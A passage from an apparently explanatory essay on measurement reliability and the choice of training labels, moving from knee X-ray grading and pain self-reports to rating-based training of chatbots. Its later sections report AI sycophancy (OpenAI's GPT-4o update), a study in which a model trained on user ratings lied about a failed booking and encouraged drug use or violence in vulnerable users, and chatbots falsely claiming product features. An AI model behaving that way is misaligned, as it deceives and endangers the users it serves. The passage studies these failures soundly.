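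Some of this range comes from differences in the patients studied. If nearly all the knees in a study look alike, the variance between patients is small and the ICC is low, even if the readers are just as careful as in other studies. The patients in Wright and colleagues' study were 28 years old on average. In the European study, about a quarter of the knees had no osteoarthritis and another quarter had a grade of 3 or 4, so the readers had more obvious differences to agree on. Developers should therefore measure reliability on the kind of patients their model will be used for.

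Disagreement over a single grade can affect whether a patient gets surgery. According to the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading*, several US insurers approve a knee replacement only if the grade is 3 or 4.

The pain score looks more reliable than the grade in most of these studies, but the comparison is not quite fair because the KOOS studies compare each patient's scores from two tests, while the grading studies compare different readers. A reader who grades every knee too high disagrees with the other readers, which lowers the inter-rater figure. Retesting does not detect a patient who rates every pain too high, because the patient makes the same error both times and there is no second rater to compare with.

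### How reliability limits a model's accuracy

Random error weakens the correlation between two measures, because it adds variation to each without adding to what they have in common. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

This attenuation formula also means that measurement error limits how well a model can appear to perform. A perfect model would predict the error-free part of every patient's score. Its predictions would have a reliability of 1 and a true correlation of 1 with the construct, so their correlation with the recorded scores would be the square root of the scores' reliability. R² is the square of that correlation, so it would equal the reliability, and no model could exceed that without predicting the errors.

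For a KOOS pain score with a reliability of 0.80 to 0.87, the highest possible R² equals the reliability. The knee pain model reached 0.16. Dividing by the reliability suggests it would have reached only 0.18 to 0.20 against error-free pain scores, so noisy questionnaires are not the main reason the model explains so little of the variation between patients.

With a reliability of 0.38 for the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a model that perfectly recovered the average grade of a large panel of surgeons would still have an R² of 0.38 against one surgeon's grades. A developer who did not know the reliability might spend months trying to improve the model. The same problem affects reward models when annotators give inconsistent answers.

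Unlike random error, which lowers a good model's score, systematic error can raise a bad model's score if the model can predict it. For example, if the readers at one clinic always grade half a point too high, a network that recognizes the clinic can learn to do the same, and its R² will go up.

Averaging several ratings of each case raises the limit. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings, each with reliability r:

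reliability of the average = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

A single rating with a reliability of 0.5 contains equal amounts of real variance and error variance. Averaging four such ratings leaves the real variance unchanged and cuts the error variance to a quarter, so the reliability becomes 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8.

| Reliability of one rating | Average of 2 | Average of 4 | Average of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
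| 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The first few extra ratings of each case help most. Developers who can't afford several ratings for every case can collect them only for the test set. This is because training already averages over many similar cases, while the final accuracy figure depends on how good the test labels are.

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the errors in different ratings are unrelated, which is often untrue. The KOOS pain score, for example, combines nine questions. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent such questions are with each other, uses much the same arithmetic as Spearman–Brown. If the nine answers correlate at about 0.6 on average, the formula gives 0.93, which is the alpha that de Groot and colleagues found in patients with moderate disease. But the retest ICC in those patients was 0.87, and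 in patients with mild disease it was 0.80 against an alpha of 0.94. A likely reason is that someone having a bad day gives worse answers to all nine questions, and averaging the answers does not remove that shared error.

Expert labels can have the same problem. The Osteoarthritis Initiative's readers graded the X-rays from a patient's five visits together and knew which one came first. If a reader misjudged a knee, the mistake may well have carried through all five grades, so averaging them would help less than the formula predicts.

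### When a noisier source is more accurate

Suppose an expert and the patients each rate the patients' pain from 0 to 10. The expert's random errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, but the expert also rates one group of patients 1 point too low on average. The patients' random errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, but their ratings are unbiased.

A developer who looked only at reliability would choose the expert. If patients' true pain has a standard deviation of 2 points within the group, reliability is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, for the expert and 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5, for the self-reports. A second expert with the same bias would agree with the first, making the expert labels look even better.

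Now suppose the developer uses each source to estimate the average pain of n members of that group. The expected squared error of an average is

mean squared error = (systematic error)² + (standard deviation of random error)² / n

This gives 1 + 1/n for the expert and 4/n for the self-reports.

| Number of patients averaged | Expert | Self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
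| 10 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.04 |

For a single patient, the expert is the better source despite the bias in the expert's ratings. When scores are averaged over three patients, the two sources are equally good, and with more than three, self-reports are better. At 100 patients, the typical error is about 1 point for the expert and 0.2 points for self-reports.

The bottom rows of this table describe a model trained on thousands of cases better than the top rows do, because its prediction for each patient is roughly an average of the labels of similar patients. The model will therefore remove most of the noise in the self-reports, but it will keep the expert's lean if the input reveals who belongs to the group. The expert has no lean for patients outside the group, so the expert's error for them is 1/n, while the self-reports' error is still 4/n. The expert is therefore better for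 these patients at any sample size, although both errors are tiny with 100 patients.

The self-reports do better in this example because they have no systematic error, which is a generous assumption. If they are biased by b points in the same group, their error becomes b² + 4/n, and they do better than the expert only when n is larger than 3 / (1 − b²). A bias of 0.5 points raises the threshold from three patients to four, and a bias of 0.9 points raises it to almost 16. If the bias is 1 point or more in either direction, the self-reports never do better than the expert, however much data the developer collects. So the choice depends mostly on the size of each source's systematic error, which the reliability figures do not measure.

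### Group differences in how people answer

Pain can't be measured directly, so researchers usually test a pain questionnaire by checking whether it relates to other measures as they predicted. De Groot and colleagues, for example, predicted that KOOS pain would correlate at 0.6 or more with a line on which patients marked their pain. The correlation was 0.79 in patients with mild disease and 0.69 in those with moderate disease, but only 0.28 in one of the five patient groups. These figures leave out the minus sign, which arises because the two scales run in opposite directions.

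At least 60% of the predictions held for patients with mild or moderate disease and for those who had recently received a new knee. Less than 45% held for patients who were waiting for a knee replacement or had undergone a second one. The questionnaire may therefore be less valid for the people whose surgery is under discussion. This kind of test also has the same weakness as the EQ-5D comparison in the lung cancer study, because a patient's answering habits affect every questionnaire they fill in.

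Researchers can look for such habits by comparing groups. A question shows differential item functioning when people with the same level of the construct answer it differently depending on their group. The KOOS, for example, asks about pain on stairs. People who live on one floor and rarely climb stairs might report less pain on this question than others whose knees hurt just as much.

To test a question for this, researchers compare people from different groups who have the same score on the remaining questions:

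answer = a + b × (score on the other questions) + c × group + d × (score × group) + error

If c differs clearly from zero, one group gives higher answers to this question than the other at every level of pain. If d differs clearly from zero, the size of the difference between the groups depends on how much pain people have. Researchers can then reword the question, drop it or score it separately for each group.

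The test can find one or two questions that are biased for a group, but not a bias that affects every question. If one group gave every answer half a step too high, its score on the other questions would also be too high, and c would be close to zero. The racial gap that remained in the knee study after controlling for the network's score could include such a bias, which testing the questions one by one would not rule out.

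To check whether two groups use a pain scale the same way, researchers can ask both to rate an anchoring vignette, which is a short description of an invented patient. It might say that a woman's knee wakes her twice a night and that she needs a handrail on the stairs. If one group rates her pain at 5 on average and the other at 6, they are probably using the scale differently, and the one-point gap is an estimate of how much to adjust their self-reports. The method works only if both groups picture the same amount of pain when they read the vignette, and if people rate her by the same standard they use for themselves.

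Translation can introduce differences too. For the Dutch KOOS, two people translated the Swedish original, two others translated the result back without seeing the original, and 15 patients confirmed that they understood the questions. This should catch mistranslations, but it cannot establish that a score of 60 represents the same pain in both languages. *Knee Injury and Osteoarthritis Outcome Score (KOOS)* (Collins et al., 2016) reviews the research and concludes that the questionnaire's retest reliability is adequate but that its validity across cultures needs more study.

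### Standards that shift as patients adapt

The way a person uses a scale can also change over time. Someone who has had a bad knee for five years may rate their pain "moderate" on a day they would have called "severe" in the first month. Researchers call this response shift, and it is a problem for training because the same score then represents different amounts of pain in different records. If the model also receives the date of diagnosis, it can learn to predict less pain for long-term patients than for newer patients whose knees hurt just as much.

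The then-test is the usual check for whether a person's rating standard has changed. Suppose a patient rates her pain at 6 before treatment and 3 afterward. Researchers then ask her to re-rate her pre-treatment pain by her current standard. If she answers 8, she has improved by 5 points by that standard instead of the 3 points in the records, and the 2-point difference estimates how far her standard moved.

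But she may also have misremembered. Patients who expect a treatment to work could recall their earlier pain as worse than it was, which would look exactly like response shift. Vignettes avoid this problem because she rates the same description of an invented patient each time and doesn't have to remember her own pain. If she gave that patient a 6 last year and a 4 now, her standard has probably changed.

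Developers who have only existing records can regress the pain score on time since diagnosis while holding an outside measure constant, such as the distance patients walk in six minutes. If patients with the same walking distance report less pain the longer they have been ill, their standards may have shifted. They may also be in less pain because they have learned to walk in a way that spares the knee. This result is therefore a reason to follow up with vignettes before adjusting the scores.

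### What patients remember

Most questionnaires ask about a past period, so the answers depend on memory. *Evaluating the Impact of an mHealth Platform*, a trial of an app for patients with pain after dental surgery, describes a study by Redelmeier and a colleague in which patients rated the pain of a colonoscopy 20 to 30 minutes after it ended. Their ratings depended heavily on the worst pain and the pain near the end, and did not reflect the average pain during the procedure.

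This pattern, the peak–end rule, can lead people to remember a procedure as less painful even when it caused more pain in total. Suppose one patient's procedure lasts ten minutes and ends at its most painful point, an 8. Another patient has the same ten minutes followed by five more at a pain level of 3. The second patient suffers more in total, but if both remember the average of the peak and the end, the first will recall an 8 and the second a 5.5.

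Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested almost exactly this in *Memories of colonoscopy*. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or to one in which the tip of the instrument stayed in the rectum for a short extra period at the end. Patients who had the longer procedure ranked it as slightly less unpleasant (4.1 on average, compared with 4.6), and their odds of returning for another colonoscopy were 1.4 times as high. Because the assignment was random, differences between the patients are unlikely to explain the difference in memory.

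The peak-end rule does not hold everywhere. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, 47 people finished an exercise test with two easier minutes. Their worst breathlessness explained 43% of the variation in the breathlessness they later recalled, and adding the final level explained nothing more. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites evidence that the influence of the peak and the end fades somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event. It also cites surveys in which people's ratings of an ordinary day followed their average mood and depended little on how the day ended. Chronic knee pain probably falls between a colonoscopy and an ordinary day, so developers can't assume that either pattern applies.

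They can test it by asking some patients to report their pain several times a day by phone, a method called ecological momentary assessment, and then to rate the week as a whole:

recalled pain = a + b × average + c × peak + d × last report + error

If c and d are close to zero, the weekly rating is a fair summary of average pain. If they are large, two patients with the same average pain can have quite different labels because one of them had a single evening of severe pain.

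Whether the difference between remembered pain and pain reported during a procedure counts as an error depends on what the model is meant to predict. For a model that predicts how much pain a procedure causes, the reports collected during the procedure are the better target. But patients in the trial returned more often after the procedure they remembered as less unpleasant, so remembered pain may be more useful to a clinic that wants to predict who will come back.

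### When experts agree and are still wrong

Experts' labels need the same scrutiny. Wright and colleagues compared X-ray grades with the cartilage damage surgeons saw through a small camera in the joint. The Kellgren–Lawrence grade correlated with that damage at only 0.30 for straight-leg X-rays and 0.42 for bent-knee ones. If these figures are for single readers, correcting for disagreement between readers raises them to roughly 0.5 and 0.6. So even a perfectly consistent reader would miss a good deal of the damage, partly because X-rays do not show cartilage. The surgeons' own ratings also contained some error, which would lower the correlation too.

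The same study includes a case in which reliability improved but validity did not. Across the six grading scales it compared, agreement on bent-knee X-rays was higher when the image included both knees (an ICC of 0.65) than when it included one (0.54). The correlation with cartilage damage was nearly the same, at 0.35 with both knees and 0.36 with one.

AI assistance can also increase agreement without making every grade more accurate. In the European study, kappa rose from 0.77 to 0.85 when readers could see the grades that a commercial AI tool suggested. Three of the six junior readers also became more accurate, judged against the majority vote of three senior radiologists. But the tool had already filled in the grading form, so accepting its grades was the easiest option. RSNA reports that in about a third of the inaccurate grades, readers had accepted an incorrect suggestion. Two readers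 who accept the same wrong grade agree perfectly, and a developer who uses their grades as labels will count their agreement as evidence of quality. The senior radiologists graded the same X-rays on the same scale, so comparing the readers' grades with theirs could not reveal damage that the scale leaves out.

In *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports* (Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues, 2020), a trainee radiologist and a neurologist labeled written reports of brain scans for 12 types of abnormality. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.64, above the 0.6 that researchers commonly treat as substantial. But the trainee found only 64% of the abnormalities that a team of specialist neuroradiologists identified in the same reports.

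### How label errors reach the model

Wood and colleagues also measured what happens when a model learns from a less accurate expert. A neurologist with ten years of experience and six months of training for the task judged whether each report described a normal or an abnormal scan. The neurologist was right 93% of the time but missed 23% of the abnormal reports. The researchers then trained one classifier on the neurologist's labels and another on a neuroradiologist's, and set both to catch 90% of abnormal reports. The classifier trained on the neurologist's labels wrongly flagged 10.5% of the normal reports, compared with 2.3% for the other.

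This test used neuroradiologists' consensus labels as the correct answers, which favors the classifier that learned from a neuroradiologist. To check the specialists' labels, the researchers also compared labels taken from reports with labels that neuroradiologists assigned by looking at the scans. The report labels identified 99% of abnormal scans but were much less accurate for some specific findings, identifying 69% of bleeds and 70% of cases of hydrocephalus, a buildup of fluid in the brain.

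In most of these cases the radiologist had left the finding out of the report rather than misread the scan. Radiologists often omit less urgent findings, and they write for the doctor who ordered the scan. They are more likely to mention subtle brain shrinkage if that doctor suspects dementia than if the patient has an aneurysm. A model trained on such labels partly learns when radiologists consider shrinkage worth mentioning, so its error depends on why the patient came to the hospital.

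*Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (Kooklan, 2026) found similar omissions in knee MRI reports. The data came from a public competition with 4,407 scans, 58 of which had labels from specialists who had examined the images. The specialists found excess fluid in 35 of the 58 knees. The written reports called it absent in 13 of those 35 and did not mention it in another four.

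An image model trained on labels taken from the reports did not reproduce all of these errors. It matched the specialists on excess fluid better than the reports did, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.82. This is plausibly because radiologists' omissions were partly random, so over thousands of scans the model still learned that reports are more likely to mention fluid when it is visible. But if reports mention fluid too rarely across all knees, the model can underestimate its probability in every knee and still rank the knees correctly. The AUC would not reveal this problem because it measures only the ranking.

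A model can still learn reporting habits that differ between hospitals. Kooklan adjusted a model's scores according to how often reports from each type of scanner mentioned a finding. The adjustment improved agreement with the reports but not with the specialists. Only 58 scans had specialist labels, so the test could have missed a small real improvement, and Kooklan describes all the results as exploratory. But a developer who could test only against the reports would have seen better agreement and kept the adjustment.

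## When the affected person's report is the wrong target

Training on self-reports can cause errors as serious as those from training on expert labels. A report is likely to be a poor target if the person cannot observe the outcome, the outcome comes after the report, training on the report mostly rewards something other than the outcome, or the model in training can influence what people report. The errors in these cases are usually systematic.

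### Developers who felt faster with AI

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can judge if a tool they use every day saves them time. The researchers, from the AI evaluation organization METR, studied 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models from early 2025.

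The programmers' tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and at the end of the study they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it. A programmer who believes that AI saved 20% must think the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes. Nobody can observe that figure, because the programmer does each task only once. The programmers were much more accurate about what they could observe. On the same tasks, the estimated slowdown was 24% using their reported working times and 25% using the length of the screen recordings. The headline figure of 19% also comes from the programmers' reports of how long each task took.

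The developers may have mistaken a drop in effort for a drop in time. Some said working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. A company that trained a coding assistant on reports of time saved could end up with one that makes work feel easier without making it faster.

The slowdown applies to tools from early 2025. In August of that year, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero. METR considers this very weak evidence because the people who expected most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out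 of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The true speedup is therefore probably larger, and METR thinks it likely that AI was making these programmers faster by early 2026.

The developers in METR (2025) may now be right that AI saves them time, but their belief is not a good measurement, because they also held it when AI was slowing them down. METR considers the slowdown a less robust finding than people's poor estimates of the speedup. In a later survey (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier findings in mind.

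Some burdens also fall on other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the company Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. A developer reporting on their own day may not know how long a colleague spent checking their code.

### Rating medical advice before its effects are known

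A patient can say at once whether an answer about chest pain is clear and reassuring, but may not find out until days later whether the advice was good. A rating collected straight after the answer therefore can't reflect how good the advice was.

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's medical questions, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI answers. In one experiment, 96 members of the public each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

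| Source of the answer | Readers who judged it valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Readers trusted the low-accuracy AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and the small differences in favor of AI were not statistically significant. Clearer writing may explain part of this result, since readers rated their understanding of the low-accuracy AI answers at 4.48 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the doctors' answers.

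An answer received the "low accuracy" label even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe," so readers who trusted such an answer were not always accepting an error. The participants were also only imagining themselves as the patient, and GPT-3 was much less accurate than current models.

Lay readers looked more discerning in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), a survey that asked 115 people to judge 15 short chatbot exchanges, five of which contained inaccurate advice. Trust was about 2 points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was inaccurate. But some participants thought the inaccurate advice was accurate: 11% for heartburn, 27% for chest pain and 36% for a headache with visual disturbance. The researchers decided which advice was inaccurate without consulting a clinician. They also used only one inaccurate exchange per complaint,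 so differences in wording could explain why some errors were harder to spot.

Lay ratings therefore contain some information about accuracy, and a reward model trained on them might learn to give accurate answers higher scores on average. The ratings are least useful for plausible mistakes, because readers who don't recognize an error will rate the answer as if it were correct.

### Students who learned more but felt they had learned less

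Reports can also depend mainly on something other than the outcome developers care about. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. For one class, half the students were randomly assigned to a polished lecture and half to an active class, where students tried problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The groups swapped for the next class, on a different topic. Both versions used the same handouts and solutions.

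After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and took a 12-question test that the instructors had not seen. Students in the active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Every student experienced both methods, so differences between the groups cannot explain these results. The tests came right after the classes and did not measure how much students remembered months later.

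The ratings seem to have followed how smoothly the instructor taught. Students who found the instructor effective rated their own learning about half a standard deviation higher, and in interviews they described effective teaching as clear, organized and flowing. Once the analysis accounted for how effective students found the instructor, the type of class made no significant difference to how much they felt they had learned. Of 17 students interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed, and many described feeling frustrated or confused, which they apparently took as a sign that they were not learning.

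If developers trained a tutoring chatbot on students' feeling of learning, it could learn to give smooth explanations and stop asking students to try a problem first. Test scores would be a better target. The feeling of learning was also less closely related to test scores among students who started out knowing less physics, so the students who most need a tutor may be the least able to judge how well it teaches them.

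Deslauriers and colleagues also tried warning students about the problem. At the start of another course, an instructor gave a 20-minute talk on why active learning can feel less effective than it is. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said they felt significantly better about its effectiveness. There was no comparison group, and students who think better of active learning may still misjudge their own progress, so it is unclear whether such a talk would make their self-ratings usable as labels.

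### How users' ratings contributed to a flattering chatbot

A language model trained on ratings learns to give more of the replies that people rate highly, whatever their reasons, whereas the physics lectures did not change in response to the students' ratings.

Suppose users' ratings depend on how useful and how flattering a reply is:

rating = usefulness + 0.3 × flattery

If a rating equals usefulness plus 0.3 times flattery, and the two vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, ratings correlate with usefulness at 1/√(1 + 0.3²), or about 0.96. But if training then raises flattery by 5 points and lowers usefulness by 1, the average rating rises by half a point. A high correlation before training therefore doesn't guarantee that ratings will remain a good guide to usefulness.

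In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please users sycophancy.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which involved memory and fresher data, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the effects of these changes, so nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

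Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and later called this decision "the wrong call." The trial was a weak check because users' approval had also been part of the training target. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

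Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated this process in simulation. They trained a small open model from Meta on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one scenario, the model learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed and the user could not see the error. In another, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted approval for it.

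Even when only 2% of users would reward such encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while treating the others normally. Background descriptions helped the model by hinting that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Real conversations might offer fewer clues. But if a model did learn to single out these users, a developer who sampled 50 conversations at random would expect to find only one with a vulnerable user. Standard tests might also miss the problem, since the manipulative models often scored no worse on sycophancy and toxicity than before training.

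Chatbots in public use have shown subtler problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a team that built models to predict whether users would give a reply a thumbs-up. The predictions agreed closely with the team's usual reward model, but the team found them unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often skipped the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and gave it after the final answer, so the predictions favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to give it at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so the predictions rewarded flattery. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had a different balance of positive and negative ratings, so a reward model could predict ratings from the kind of conversation rather than the quality of the reply. The team now uses the predictions only as an extra score when it ranks candidate replies.

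However, people do not always prefer flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly replies agreed with the user in three collections of human preference data. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed less from the share in which it agreed more.

| Dataset | Who compared the replies | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
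|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers asked to choose as if they were the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall gaps are small, and some of the agreement was deserved. In Chatbot Arena, for example, the gap was 14.2 points when the user's factual claim was correct. The last column is more worrying. When the user was wrong, Chatbot Arena's voters still tended to prefer the more agreeable reply, while Community Alignment's annotators did not. The datasets differ in their conversations, replies and annotators, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters. But it does show that asking people for their preferences doesn't always reward flattery.

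### Asking a question people can answer

People who answer one question wrongly may still answer another accurately. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged how much time AI had saved them but correctly reported how long their tasks had taken. Because the trial randomly assigned the use of AI, the researchers could calculate the saving from those working times. Similarly, developers of a tutoring chatbot can ask students to solve a problem instead of asking how much they learned.

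For medical advice, developers can ask patients and clinicians to rate different qualities of an answer. In one experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people read AI answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm. The lay participants rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how trustworthy they seemed. The trust rating needs the most care because it can indicate whether patients are likely to believe an answer, but Shekar and colleagues' results suggest that it is a much weaker guide to whether they should believe it.

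A thumbs-up is good evidence that a user liked a reply, but it is misleading when developers treat it as evidence that the reply was true or helped the user later.

### Asking again after the consequences are known

If the outcome comes later, developers can delay the question. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see which products have it. If the customer rates the chatbot right after the conversation, the rating depends on what the customer believes about the product. In simplified form:

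immediate rating = average of U(s) over the outcomes the customer expects

hindsight rating = average of U(s) over outcomes simulated separately from the conversation

Here s is an outcome, such as owning a television without 8K, and U(s) is its value to the customer. The chatbot can raise the immediate rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K. It can't raise the hindsight rating this way, because the television's features in the simulation don't depend on the chatbot's claims.

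Liang and colleagues had a larger language model play the customers and simulate what happened after each purchase. They trained one chatbot on ratings from before the customer learned the outcome and another on ratings from afterward. They then tested both with 200 people, who rated the chatbot twice on a 1-to-5 scale. They measured regret by whether buyers decided to keep or return the product.

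| Chatbot trained on | Rating before learning the outcome | Rating after learning the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots had nearly the same immediate ratings. A company that compared them only on users' first impressions, as OpenAI largely did with GPT-4o, would have had no reason to reject the worse one. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with the real value of the purchase only for the chatbot that wasn't trained on them. This suggests that training on ratings can make them much less informative.

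The shop was a simple setting in which the researchers knew every product's features. A model could simulate the result of medical advice only if it could already predict fairly well whether the advice works. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations. Developers could instead wait for real outcomes, but that is slow and some users will never reply. Late reports also depend on memory, and patients in the colonoscopy trial remembered the procedure with the milder ending more favorably.

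Hindsight does not help if people never see the outcome that matters. The programmers in METR's trial gave their estimate of a 20% time saving after finishing all their tasks. They knew how long each task had taken but had to guess how long it would have taken otherwise.

### Experts also favor what sounds right

Replacing users with experts does not necessarily solve these problems. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result of their trial, and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer. The economists predicted that AI would cut working time by 39%, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%. Both groups were less accurate than the programmers, who had predicted 24%.

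Experts can also be swayed by who wrote an answer. In Shekar and colleagues' study, three physicians who knew which medical answers came from AI rated them as significantly less accurate than the doctors' answers. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, found no significant difference. The two groups may have had different standards. But the physicians who supplied the study's accuracy labels also knew they were judging AI answers, so some answers labeled "low accuracy" may have been more accurate than that.

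Style may influence experts too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) cites blinded studies in which health professionals preferred AI answers to physicians' answers, partly for their clarity and empathy. It also cites research showing that fluent answers are not always correct. The professionals may have been right, but their preference alone does not show that the AI answers were more accurate.

Automated judges can reward agreement as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with an AI judge whose scoring criteria emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the criteria played these values down. They deliberately chose values likely to have this effect, so the result doesn't show how common it is.

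Experts are most useful when they check things users can't, such as whether a recommended dose follows a guideline. In the GPT-4o case, the testers who noticed something odd were right, though they couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

### A short test before training

Developers can often tell in advance whether a report is likely to fail by asking four questions about it:

1. **Can the person observe the outcome?** If the answer requires a comparison with something that did not happen, ask only about what did happen and make the comparison with a randomized experiment.
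2. **Will the outcome be known when the person answers?** If not, ask again later, or use the early report only for what the person can already judge, such as clarity.
3. **Would the answer change if the outcome stayed the same?** To find out, show people a plain and a polished version of the same correct answer, then do the same with an incorrect one. A gap between the versions shows how much polish affects the ratings.
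4. **Could the model raise the rating without improving the outcome?** If so, keep a separate measure of the outcome out of the training target and check it throughout training. If ratings rise while that measure falls, stop training on the ratings.

Patients' pain scores do well on this test as a target for the knee X-ray model. Patients can feel their pain, had already experienced the pain they reported, and gave their answers years before the model could influence them. The third question is harder, because patients sometimes report more or less pain depending on who is asking. A thumbs-up for a chatbot's medical advice does worse. The user often can't tell whether the advice is correct, usually rates it before acting on it, and may reward a confident tone. Training on these ratings can then teach the model to sound more confident.

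## Choosing who gives feedback to language models

A thumbs-up combines several judgments about a reply, including whether it is correct, whether it is kind, and whether a chatbot should give such advice at all. No single group can judge all of these well. Coyne recommends collecting a separate rating for each quality and choosing its raters by the role they are meant to play.

### Three roles for raters

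Raters can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, and the designers can overrule any of these ratings they disagree with. Raters can also supply evidence about facts (is this dose safe?) or about a community's views (would most people there find this offensive?). Designers who ignore good evidence are making a mistake. Finally, raters can exercise authority, like a small legislature that represents the public. Their decision then counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers think it is wrong.

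Each role calls for a different way of collecting the ratings.

| Role | Whom to choose | Example question | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who tend to agree with the designers | Which reply best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own answers | Majority vote |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Measure agreement between raters | Usually majority vote |
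| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people here find this offensive? | Avoid both of the checks above | Keep the share who said yes |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to produce this? | Avoid both of the checks above | Majority rule is a starting point, but needs a moral argument |

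Coyne rejects the usual checks for the last two roles because we should expect people who represent a varied public to disagree. Developers can still check whether each rater gives the same answers a week later.

Some roles undermine each other when combined. Raters can't exercise independent authority if the designers hire only people who agree with them and overrule any who don't. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because guessing what the company considers harmful is a different task from judging what is harmful. Coyne allows an exception when the designers themselves aim to follow the facts or the community's views. Evidence and authority fit together best. A jury's verdict, for example, carries weight both because the jurors heard the evidence and because the court drew them at random from the public.

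Coyne finds minor cases of self-defeat in well-known projects. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Yet they also asked candidates how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, so they seem to have wanted independent evidence too. Calling this self-defeating seems harsh, because the researchers may have wanted raters who know what offends people, which is the exception Coyne allows.

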